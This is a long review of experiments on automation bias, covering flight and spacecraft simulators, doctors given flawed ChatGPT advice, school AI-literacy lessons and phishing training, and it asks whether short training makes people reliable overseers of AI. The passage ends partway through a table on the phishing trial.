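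Nine of the 44 students who had not experienced an earlier wrong diagnosis accepted the final wrong one, compared with two of the 44 who had. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no reliable difference.

Reichenbach and colleagues also tracked the students' trust in the aid over the longer sessions. Trust dropped sharply after an early failure and took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover. But students who had seen the failure went on opening 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, with no measurable loss of time. An employer who surveyed the students' trust in the aid would have learned little about how carefully they checked it.

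The result suggests that even a single staged failure can be useful, but it depends on a difference of seven people. The early failure and the test also involved the same aid, the same day and the same kind of error. The result is therefore evidence that people learn from a failure, but the experiment did not test whether that learning lasts beyond the day or carries over to other aids and other kinds of error.

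Of the eleven students who had accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped at least one reading they needed. The other five had opened all the readings they needed, but four of them could not correctly report afterwards what they had seen. Three of the four said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it had been far too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

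*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) also reports an earlier experiment, with 56 students, in which the same problem was more common than in the one with 88. All 56 had passed a written test on how to identify and manage the faults. Fourteen then worked without an aid, and 13 of them diagnosed the critical fault correctly. The other 42 had an aid and an explicit warning to check its diagnoses, but 18 of them accepted its wrong diagnosis of the same fault.

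This is strong evidence that passing an exam does not make someone a reliable overseer. The unaided group showed that the students knew enough to find the fault, but a wrong diagnosis misled 43% of those who used the aid. Of the 18 students misled, 11 had opened every reading they needed, so an auditor inspecting the click logs would have found that most of them had completed the check. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual.

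These findings complicate Skitka's account of commission errors. Some people fail to check, and a briefing or a staged failure may get them to. Others check out of habit without taking in what they see, and telling them to check more often seems unlikely to help.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on both problems. They concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments above can be used to check this strong claim.

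| Study | Participants | What the trained group received | Effect on commission errors | Effect on omission errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, crew study | 144 students | Explanation of the bias, and orders to check | 2.59 of 6, against 3.84 with normal training | None found |
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 students | Two missed alarms during training | None found (74% erred overall) | 18% against 80% at the first missed alarm, 18% against 22% at the second |
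| Reichenbach and colleagues | 88 students | One wrong diagnosis early in the session | 4.5% against 20.4% | Not tested |

Some trained people failed in every one of these experiments, so the review is right if "prevented" means that nobody makes the error any more. The experiments do contradict the stronger claim that training achieves nothing. The review's claim about instructions holds up best, since Skitka's order to verify produced no reliable improvement and the on-screen prompt produced none. Explaining how the errors arise did help, as did experience of a failure. Manzey, who co-wrote the review, seems to have taken a similar view, because the 2012 paper recommends that designers of operator training consider giving people practical experience of automation failures.

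Everyone in the Berlin experiments received a warning, so the results show that experience adds something to a warning, but they can't show that a warning alone is worthless. Skitka's results suggest that a warning can reduce errors of commission, at least, if it explains the errors and how to avoid them. A course made up of slides and a multiple-choice exam can put its students in the position of the group that was only warned. To do more, it would have to let them work with a system and be caught out by its errors.

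The review's claim about experts also matters because an employer might hope that years of professional training would make up for a short course. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. Pilots made more correct decisions with an aid when it was accurate. When it was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that something did not fit. The pilots had far more training than any short credential requires, but the study compared types of aid and did not test training against automation bias.

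More recent reviews are less categorical than the 2010 conclusion, but they do not overturn it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) apply the concept to AI. They warn that the bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system, and they treat an organisation's training and policies as one of several influences on the bias. Sterz and colleagues (2024) judged the benefits of training inconsistent, which fairly describes the table above. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found the same inconsistency among experiments on reliance on AI advice.

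The older experiments also made oversight easier than it usually is at work. Students with four or more hours of practice knew their simulator thoroughly, and they met failures far more often than someone watching a good AI system would. They could check the aid against instruments that were always right, but someone reviewing a hiring model's rankings has no such instrument, and a proper check might take longer than doing the job by hand. Effort mattered even in the simulator, where students with the most automated aid skipped more of the check when the fault was complicated. Researchers have since given working doctors 20 hours of AI training and then shown them wrong AI advice, which is closer to the conditions an employer cares about.

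Other limits could mean that the experiments understate what training can do. Manzey and colleagues point out that over-reliance develops over months and years in real workplaces, while they had to reproduce it in a few hours. The training was also brief, consisting of one briefing, or one or two staged failures of a single kind. No trainees practised on many kinds of failure over weeks, with feedback each time on what they had missed.

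## Doctors with 20 hours of AI training, tested on wrong AI advice

The students in the Berlin experiments had a day or two of experience with their machine. A team led from Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan has since reported three similar randomised trials on qualified doctors, with ChatGPT in place of the spacecraft's diagnostic aid. Every participant had taken a short course on AI beforehand.

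The course in the 2025 trials lasted 20 hours. It covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. LUMS says it also taught doctors to recognise when the AI gets things wrong. The registry record *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva) lists hands-on practice among the entry requirements. The IAPP recommends more than 20 hours of study for its governance exam, but the Lahore course was much closer to an operator's work. The participants also already knew medicine, which no AI course could have taught them in 20 hours.

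### What trained doctors gained from ChatGPT

The earliest trial ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and tested whether ChatGPT helps doctors who have learned to use it. After the course, the researchers randomly assigned 60 doctors to work with either ChatGPT and conventional resources or conventional resources alone. The doctors had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, which are short written patient cases. Under the plan registered in advance in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), they had to name three possible diagnoses, list findings for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose next steps. Experts scored the answers as percentages.

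*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that, among the 58 doctors who finished, those with ChatGPT scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted gain was 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes a case.

But ChatGPT on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they would have done better on average by copying its answers. That looks like under-reliance, although some of the doctors may have prompted it badly. The doctors did beat ChatGPT in 31% of cases, and these are the cases where an overseer is needed. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, the computer scientist who led the study, told LUMS that they involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed.

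The Lahore trial had no untrained doctors using ChatGPT, so nobody can say how much of the 27.5-point gain came from the course. In an earlier trial without such a course, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), US doctors were given access to GPT-4. The 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The difference between the two trials may not be due to training, because the American doctors had far less to gain. Their Pakistani counterparts scored only 43% without AI. The Lahore team also used a newer model.

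### What wrong advice cost them

The trial most relevant to oversight ran from June to August 2025. Researchers gave 44 trained doctors 75 minutes to work through six vignettes, with a ChatGPT recommendation for each that they could consult or ignore. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them. The cases came in random order so that nobody could detect a pattern.

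The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that doctors scored an average of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The adjusted gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The accuracy of the doctors' top-choice diagnosis was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

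These averages understate the harm from flawed advice, because doctors in the flawed-advice group still received sound advice on half of their cases. If they did as well on those as the other group did, they averaged about 62% on the three cases with flawed advice, about 23 points below the other group. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice.

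The preprint attributes the gap to automation bias, but part of it may have a more innocent cause. Suppose a doctor reads a flawed recommendation, recognises the error and throws the advice out. The doctor must now solve the case alone, without the help that the other group is getting. The access trial suggests that this help is worth a lot, so scores on the flawed cases could fall even if no doctor believed a single planted error. To separate doctors who were misled from doctors who merely went without help, the trial would have needed a group with no AI. (Borrowing the 42.6% from the access trial won't do. Doctors with ordinary ChatGPT advice scored 71.4% in that trial and 84.9% in this one, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.)

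### When doctors give up a right answer

Other clinical experiments recorded what doctors concluded without AI, and they leave little doubt that wrong advice does mislead.

In an experiment on torn knee ligaments, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals read the same 200 MRI scans once with an AI diagnosis and once without, two weeks apart. Beforehand, the researchers explained how accurate the system was, showed examples of its right and wrong diagnoses, and told the clinicians not to rely on it completely. The clinicians' accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. With the AI, they corrected 833 wrong answers but changed 132 right answers to wrong ones. When a clinician alone was right and the AI was wrong, the clinician switched to the wrong answer about one time in four. Those 132 changes made up 45.5% of the clinicians' mistakes with AI, yet in interviews afterwards the clinicians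 denied that the AI had misled them.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI answer with its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases.

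Doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. Any sensible course would tell people to check the sources, yet doctors who mistakenly found support there were more likely to accept the error than those who found none. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so the well-cited errors may have been harder to spot. Still, the doctors resemble the Berlin students who opened every reading they needed and accepted the wrong diagnosis anyway.

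AI can also mislead people by missing a finding. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers caught a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. These are omission errors, the kind that Skitka's briefing did not reduce in student pilots. The test set included 14 false negatives and 14 false positives (Hall 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*), far more AI failures than a clinic would see.

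Professional experience helps people resist wrong AI advice, but not enough to rely on. In another mammography experiment in Sánchez's review, 27 radiologists read scans alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a narrower difference, with automation bias in 41.7% of manipulated cases for the least experienced readers and 30.0% for the most experienced. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, found a much stronger protective effect of seniority (odds ratio 0.09), but it involved only about 20 radiology trainees at two levels of training.

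Very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms on which the AI gave wrong advice. A 20-hour course might help where years of experience did not, because it could teach them about AI, while experience teaches them about breasts. The Lahore trials can't settle whether it would.

### What an untrained group would add

Every doctor in the planted-error trial had taken the course. As Sánchez notes, the trial shows that training did not prevent the effect in these doctors, but it does not measure the effect of training or show that training is useless. A headline such as "AI training fails to protect doctors" would overstate the result, and so would a course provider's citing the trial as evidence that doctors need the course.

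A trial with four groups would provide the missing comparison with untrained doctors. Researchers would randomly assign doctors to take the course or wait for it, then randomly give each doctor error-free or flawed AI advice. The table shows the trained doctors' actual scores beside three invented results for untrained doctors, all consistent with everything the Lahore team observed.

| Group | Error-free advice | Flawed advice | Gap |
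|---|---|---|---|
| Trained doctors (actual) | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 |
| Untrained, if the course protects | 85% | 62% | 23 |
| Untrained, if the course does nothing | 85% | 73% | 12 |
| Untrained, if the course only makes doctors suspicious | 92% | 73% | 19 |

In the "protects" row, the course has halved the harm from wrong advice. In the "suspicious" row, training also shrinks the gap, from 19 points to about 12, but only because trained doctors have stopped using some of the good advice. They handle wrong advice no better than before. The researchers would therefore need to compare all four scores, since a smaller gap alone would prove little. With a fifth group that had no AI, they could also tell whether wrong advice had misled doctors or just failed to help them.

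Such a trial would need about four times as many doctors, or some 176, to estimate the difference between two gaps as precisely as the Lahore team estimated one gap. That is few compared with the thousands of people who buy AI courses, and the doctors who waited could take the course after the test.

A teaching exercise with medical students has the same limit. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then had them diagnose a case before and after using a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate with the chatbot and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy had not changed. The students could apparently tell that the AI had influenced them, but not whether it had made them more accurate.

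### A traffic light beside the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), posted in June, describes a trial in which the Lahore team changed what doctors saw on screen, not their training. The 72 doctors had already had AI training, and the registered entry criteria included at least ten hours of it. All of them saw six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. About half of the doctors also saw two cues.

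The accuracy cue was a line at the top of the panel giving ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical datasets. The other cue was a rating with a traffic light for the particular recommendation. As ClinicalTrials.Veeva explains in its record of the trial, three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

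- Red meant that average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was at or above that level but short of 100%.
- Green meant 100%, and the usual safety warning stayed on the screen even then.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be anywhere from trivial to very large. The trial tested the two cues only together, so it is unclear whether the accuracy figure alone would have helped.

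The 7.6-point gain from the traffic light can't be compared directly with the 14 points that doctors lost to flawed advice in 2025, because the two scores measure different things. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the plan for the 2025 trial, gave two points for the best answer for the top diagnosis, about as much as for a correct finding or next step. The 2026 plan, reproduced in Syfrah (2026), gave 18 points for that answer and one for a correct finding or next step. The 2026 trial also had no group with error-free advice, so it can't show how much harm remained.

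The trial does support the conclusion that a course had left a gap and a simple change to the tool narrowed it. The traffic light varies from case to case, unlike Skitka's ineffective "Verify" prompt, which was the same beside every recommendation. It shows a doctor with six cases and 75 minutes which recommendations deserve the most time, which neither a general warning nor a course can do.

Other changes to the tool have had mixed results. AuntMinnieEurope reports that automation bias among junior radiologists fell from 41.7% to 20.0% when the AI also displayed heatmaps of the areas behind its diagnosis. But *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations. The knee-scan researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis whenever it was more likely to mislead than to correct would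 have cut automation bias by 41.7%. They calculated this by recombining the clinicians' existing answers, and nobody has yet worked under such a rule. A plain warning may also have some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told about AI errors later said they had noticed some, against 81.6% of those who had not been told, though it is easier to report noticing an error than to act on it.

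An interface change has practical advantages over a course because it only has to be built once, works for every user on every case, and can't be forgotten. Training 72 doctors for 20 hours each takes 1,440 hours of their time. But a traffic light protects doctors only while they use that tool, whereas a good course might also help them with the next one.

The traffic light also depends on the other models recognising the error. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and Peh and colleagues found that current models are good at spotting inserted errors. But the other models may share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, and they would then rate it highly. The doctor would see an orange or green light beside a wrong diagnosis, which might well be more persuasive than the diagnosis alone. The Lahore design can't detect this problem, but a follow-up easily could by using recommendations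 that ChatGPT had got wrong unprompted.

All 72 doctors had training, so the trial showed only that the cue adds something to a course. It did not test whether the cue would work as well for untrained doctors, or whether the course justifies its 20 hours if doctors also get the cue. Researchers could test both by randomising the course and the cue separately in a single trial.

### Written cases and real patients

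In a vignette, all the relevant facts are on one page. In a clinic, doctors have to get those facts from the patient, but they can also order a test, ask a colleague or see the patient again the next week. They therefore have chances to recover from bad advice that the Lahore participants lacked, and they have more at stake than a score.

On the other hand, half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group were wrong. Like the Berlin students, these doctors encountered errors far more often than they would with a good AI tool at work, which gave them more reason to stay alert. It is therefore unclear whether the trials overstate or understate the trouble wrong advice would cause in practice.

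There is little evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with actual patients, tested whether doctors were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, and the researchers took this as compelling evidence against direct adoption. The result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but doctors who accepted assessments that mostly matched their own opinion would produce the same result. The trial also planted no errors, so it doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a bad assessment.

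Individual doctors, however well trained, cannot detect some AI failures. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not calculate either figure. Detecting the failure required an auditor with the hospital's records, and practice with vignettes would not have enabled doctors to do it.

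Using AI may also wear down the skill that oversight relies on. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. When working without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI detection and 22.4% in the three months after. The study compared two periods rather than randomised groups, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, an overseer's competence on the day of the exam is a poor guide to their competence after a year with the tool, and an employer would have to retest them without AI.

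## One-session AI lessons and what they change

The Lahore trials included no untrained doctors for comparison. A few other teams have compared people with and without an AI lesson, mostly in schools and with single-session lessons. The pupils are far from being professional overseers, but they too must decide when to believe an AI.

### Four minutes of reading

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. They randomly chose 19 to read a text about how ChatGPT works, what mistakes it makes (with screenshots of real ones), and how to use it sensibly. The other 17 read only the opening of that text, a general introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The full text took 4.3 minutes to read on average, and the opening took 0.9.

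The pupils then did eight maths puzzles from a competition for children four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with an answer from ChatGPT, and four of the eight answers were wrong. The pupils could use ChatGPT's answer or pick one of four others.

The pupils accepted 52% of ChatGPT's wrong answers. Some of these contained errors that a careful reader could catch without solving the puzzle. In a puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils accepted its answer.

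| | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 44% | 51% |
| Correct answers rejected | 19% | 37% |
| Discrimination, d' | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Criterion, c | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The percentages come from Puppart and Aru, and the last two rows are calculated from them using the signal detection formulas. The pupils who had the lesson were more suspicious of ChatGPT and, if anything, worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The rise in rejected correct answers is statistically significant, but the rise in rejected wrong answers is not, and with so few pupils the fall in d' could easily be chance. A researcher who had planted only wrong answers would have recorded a slight improvement and missed the rise in rejected correct answers.

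Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson put pupils off ChatGPT in general, because pupils should then have rejected more of the wrong answers too. But 19 pupils are too few to rule out a general aversion. If the lesson had made pupils more suspicious without changing their ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones (a discrimination score of 0.73), they would have rejected about 58% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones. The observed rates of 51% and 37% could differ from these by chance.

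Pupils who rejected a wrong answer were also only slightly better than chance at finding the right one, so an overseer with the same skills could stop an AI system's error but usually could not correct it. The pupils rejected wrong answers 69 times and then chose the correct option 22 times, or 32%, when guessing among four options would have given 25%.

The pupils who had the lesson said they now knew more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, so a feedback form at the end of a course would have shown a success. They did not report knowing much more about its limitations, although the text covered them at length. Puppart and Aru suggest they may have known about these already. If so, they accepted wrong answers despite knowing about the limitations before the lesson.

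The experiment is too small to show that short texts never work, and Puppart and Aru cite two that worked. In a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin, people over-relied less on a model after a short text warned them that it did worse on unfamiliar data.

### Two hours of practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer lesson, a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. Part of the workshop explained how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. For the rest, pupils practised in small groups. They received a task and a suggested prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked a further question if necessary.

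Two days later, the pupils and a control group who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the six prompts left out information that the chatbot needed, and nobody told the pupils this.

Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. Their judgements of whether the chatbot had answered correctly also tracked the quality of the prompt more closely. Their final answers scored slightly higher, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

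The evidence that the pupils had become better at telling good prompts from poor ones is weaker. They accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts too (74.4% against 79.2%). Their d' for prompts was 0.53 against 0.28 in the control group, but the difference could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made pupils more likely to act on problems they noticed. The follow-up questions fit that reading, since the pupils who asked them had accepted the prompt and then judged the reply inadequate.

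Extra suspicion also did less harm to these pupils than to the Estonians. In the control group, pupils who replaced a good prompt with their own wording tended to get worse results than with the suggested one. Workshop pupils who did the same did not, probably because they had practised writing prompts. They could also ask another question when they doubted an answer, whereas the Estonian pupils could only accept or reject it. A false alarm does little harm if the overseer can follow it up with a question, and employers can make that possible with or without a course.

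There are several reasons to trust this result less than one from a randomised trial:

- The timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, so the two groups may have differed beforehand. Their attitudes to AI were similar, but nobody tested their ability in science.
- Of the 162 pupils who began, 116 remained in the analysis. Twenty-seven had attended the workshop but were absent for the test, and 19 did not finish all six problems. If the less committed pupils dropped out, the workshop would look better than it was.
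- The control group had no alternative session. The others had just spent two hours learning to question chatbots and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.
- A test after two days shows nothing about the following term.

The workshop also trained something narrower than oversight. Clerc and colleagues say they did not try to teach pupils to check facts against outside sources or to decide when to avoid AI altogether. A wrong diagnosis in fluent prose is harder to spot than a poor prompt, which is a visible flaw in the pupil's own request, and the French study included no planted errors of this kind.

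### A trial that takes the support away

*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes a larger, completed trial that could address several of these weaknesses. It involved 480 second-year students at three vocational colleges in Chongqing, China. Xiong randomly assigned 24 whole classes to get access to a chatbot during a careers course, lessons in a five-step decision-making procedure, both, or neither. The steps were to define the decision, review the evidence, compare the alternatives, weigh the criteria, and then act and update. Over four weekly 45-minute sessions, teachers gradually reduced the prompts that guided students through these steps.

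Students then received ten pieces of AI advice without the procedure in front of them. Some of the advice was correct, some contained a factual error, and some ignored a constraint or what the person in the scenario valued. To score on an item, students had to respond suitably to the advice, reach a sound final judgement and explain it adequately, so a student who rejected all the advice would do badly.

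Xiong has not yet published any results. Xiong registered the trial only after finishing it, so outsiders cannot confirm that the main outcomes were fixed in advance. Dropout was also uneven. Of the 120 students who had both the chatbot and the procedure, 114 took the advice test, compared with 103 of the 120 who had the chatbot alone. Still, all four groups spent the same hours in class, so simply having had a lesson could not explain a difference between them.

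### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

Most AI courses include a warning that the system can be wrong, and researchers have tested such a warning on its own. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, had participants play a doctor who classifies tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominate. An imaginary AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong on ten, always on the same type of sample. The participants then classified 25 more without it.

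In the experiment with 175 students, those who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the samples on which it erred. Those who read that 80% were correct misclassified 20%, and those who read neither figure misclassified 29%. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the error rate, but they found no reliable difference between the two wordings. Only the "20% wrong" group differed reliably from the uninformed group, and only in the later samples.

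In an experiment with 198 participants, a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased cut errors on the faulty cases from about 30% to 17%. In a repeat with 243 participants, warned people made errors on 32% of those cases and unwarned people on 35%, which is no real difference. People who did the task without AI made errors on only 4%, so almost all the mistakes on these cases came from following the AI.

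The repeat also shows that knowing an AI's error rate helps little. Unwarned participants estimated afterwards that about 19% of the recommendations had been wrong, close to the true 16.7%, yet they had followed a third of the wrong ones. They could not tell from the error rate which samples to check.

The warnings did no harm in this task, because warned participants did as well as the others when the AI was right. But anyone could find the answer by looking at the sample, as Skitka's students could by looking at a gauge. Warnings have done worse where checking is harder. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from a German research centre, describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified geometric shapes with an AI whose advice deteriorated. Calls to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

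Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found a similar trade-off in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a study of 400 online participants. Participants answered difficult reasoning questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong. The researchers compared plain advice with three alternatives: advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with the words the model was unsure of highlighted, and advice without the final answer. The alternatives generally reduced over-reliance but also made people use less of the good advice.

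The reminder did better on the reasoning questions, where it reduced both kinds of mistake. This is surprising because the word "Verify" changed nothing in Skitka's experiment. The reminder did not reduce both kinds of mistake when people estimated the number of beans in a photograph. One explanation is that a reader can reread an argument and find the flaw, but cannot check an estimate of beans. Bo and colleagues did not test this, and success on one of two tasks may also be luck.

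### Whether AI-literate people judge better

Researchers can also skip the lesson and test whether people who already know more about AI use it better. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely than "extremely familiar" ones to choose the treatment that the AI recommended. The result doesn't show whether the more familiar clinicians relied on the AI when they should have.

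Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) ran an online programming experiment with good and bad advice, reported in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*. In the study's plan, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, they predicted that AI-literate people would take less bad advice and then be readier than others to accept good advice on the next task. They found that AI-literate participants did take less advice, "especially while receiving bad advice, but not exclusively". AI literacy therefore went with some ability to tell good advice from bad, but also with some general mistrust of advice.

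The plan also describes an experiment by Pinski and colleagues with a seemingly opposite result: people who had read about AI delegated 14 percentage points more decisions to it. In that experiment, though, the AI mostly improved people's performance. A lesson that raises trust will look good when the AI is usually right, while one that raises suspicion will look good when researchers have made half of the AI's answers wrong. Course providers could use either kind of test to make their own courses look good.

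In the study described in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people with higher AI literacy scores also judged their own results less accurately. The 246 American participants solved 20 reasoning problems with ChatGPT available. On average, they got 13 right and believed they had got 16.5. An overseer who overestimates how well the work is going has less reason to check it, so this finding initially seems to weaken the case for AI literacy training.

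But the literacy scores came from a questionnaire in which people rated their own understanding of AI. People inclined to think well of themselves will report both a good grasp of AI and a good result on the problems, and this alone could produce the correlation. The 22 people who scored highest on the problems and the 110 who scored lowest rated their critical appraisal of AI almost identically, at 5.05 and 5.02. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-ratings and objective tests of AI literacy do not match. In the French study too, neither pupils' views of AI nor their ratings of their own thinking habits predicted how they used the chatbot or how well they scored.

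An exam like the AIGP at least tests knowledge, so the Aalto result does not show that certificate holders are overconfident. But it means that a survey in which staff say they feel more competent after a course provides almost no evidence about whether they can oversee AI systems.

### What separates the lessons that worked

The French workshop lasted about thirty times as long as the Estonian text, which may fully explain their different results. But Morrill and Noetel got results in five minutes, and the US intelligence analysts improved after half an hour.

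A more likely explanation is that the better lessons gave people something specific to look for, or had them practise looking. The analysts learned which flaws reveal a generated image. Chiang and Yin's readers learned which kind of data the model did worse on. The French pupils made predictions about prompts and saw straight away whether they were right. The Estonian pupils learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes in general, which gave them a reason to doubt all eight answers but no way to tell which were wrong. Vicente and Matute's warning was also too general, and its benefit disappeared when the experiment was repeated.

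This explanation rests on comparing studies that differ in nearly everything else, including participants' ages, the subject and what the researchers measured. Nobody gave the Estonian text to the French pupils, or tested the French workshop on wrong answers. Researchers could test the explanation by randomly assigning people to read about AI errors, practise finding them, or spend the same time on something unrelated, and then giving all three groups the same test.

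Schoolchildren are an imperfect substitute for professionals. The French pupils worked on ungraded exercises, and the Estonians' only reward was a chance to win a 20-euro book voucher. A professional has more reason to be careful, and usually knows the subject well enough to work out the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. But the Lahore doctors had these advantages too, and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

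The Estonian pupils are probably a better guide to overseers who could not do the AI's task themselves. A bank clerk who signs off on a credit model's decisions usually cannot recalculate them, so a general lesson on how AI can be wrong would leave the clerk in roughly the same position as the pupils, with more doubts and no way to resolve them.

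## Phishing training: what mandatory short courses achieved in security

The AI lessons in the previous section were given to a few hundred people at most, who were usually tested within days. Researchers in computer security have run similar experiments on tens of thousands of people at work. Many employers make all their staff take a short course on recognising phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a harmful link, opening an infected file or typing in a password. These employers also record who has completed the course, partly to satisfy regulators and insurers.

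Like people who oversee AI systems, staff who guard against phishing have to notice rare deceptions while doing other work. Their performance is unusually easy to measure, because employers send harmless imitations of phishing emails without warning and count who clicks. No issuer of an AI credential appears to have run a similar test by planting errors in its holders' ordinary work without telling them when.

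### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, report a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare provider. Staff there take a security course every year and receive simulated phishing emails roughly once a month, as the US health department recommends. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation used ten different emails, and anyone who clicked on the link landed on a web page. The contents of the page depended on the group to which the researchers had randomly assigned the employee:

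- The control group saw an error message that did not mention phishing.
- Two groups saw a static page of advice, which was either general or rewritten around the email they had just fallen for.
- Two groups saw an interactive lesson with questions about an example email, which was either a general one or the email they had just fallen for.

On average across the ten emails, about 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups. This gap of 1.7 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the differences between emails. The table shows five of the ten emails, with the four kinds of training averaged in the last column.

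| Subject of the email | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
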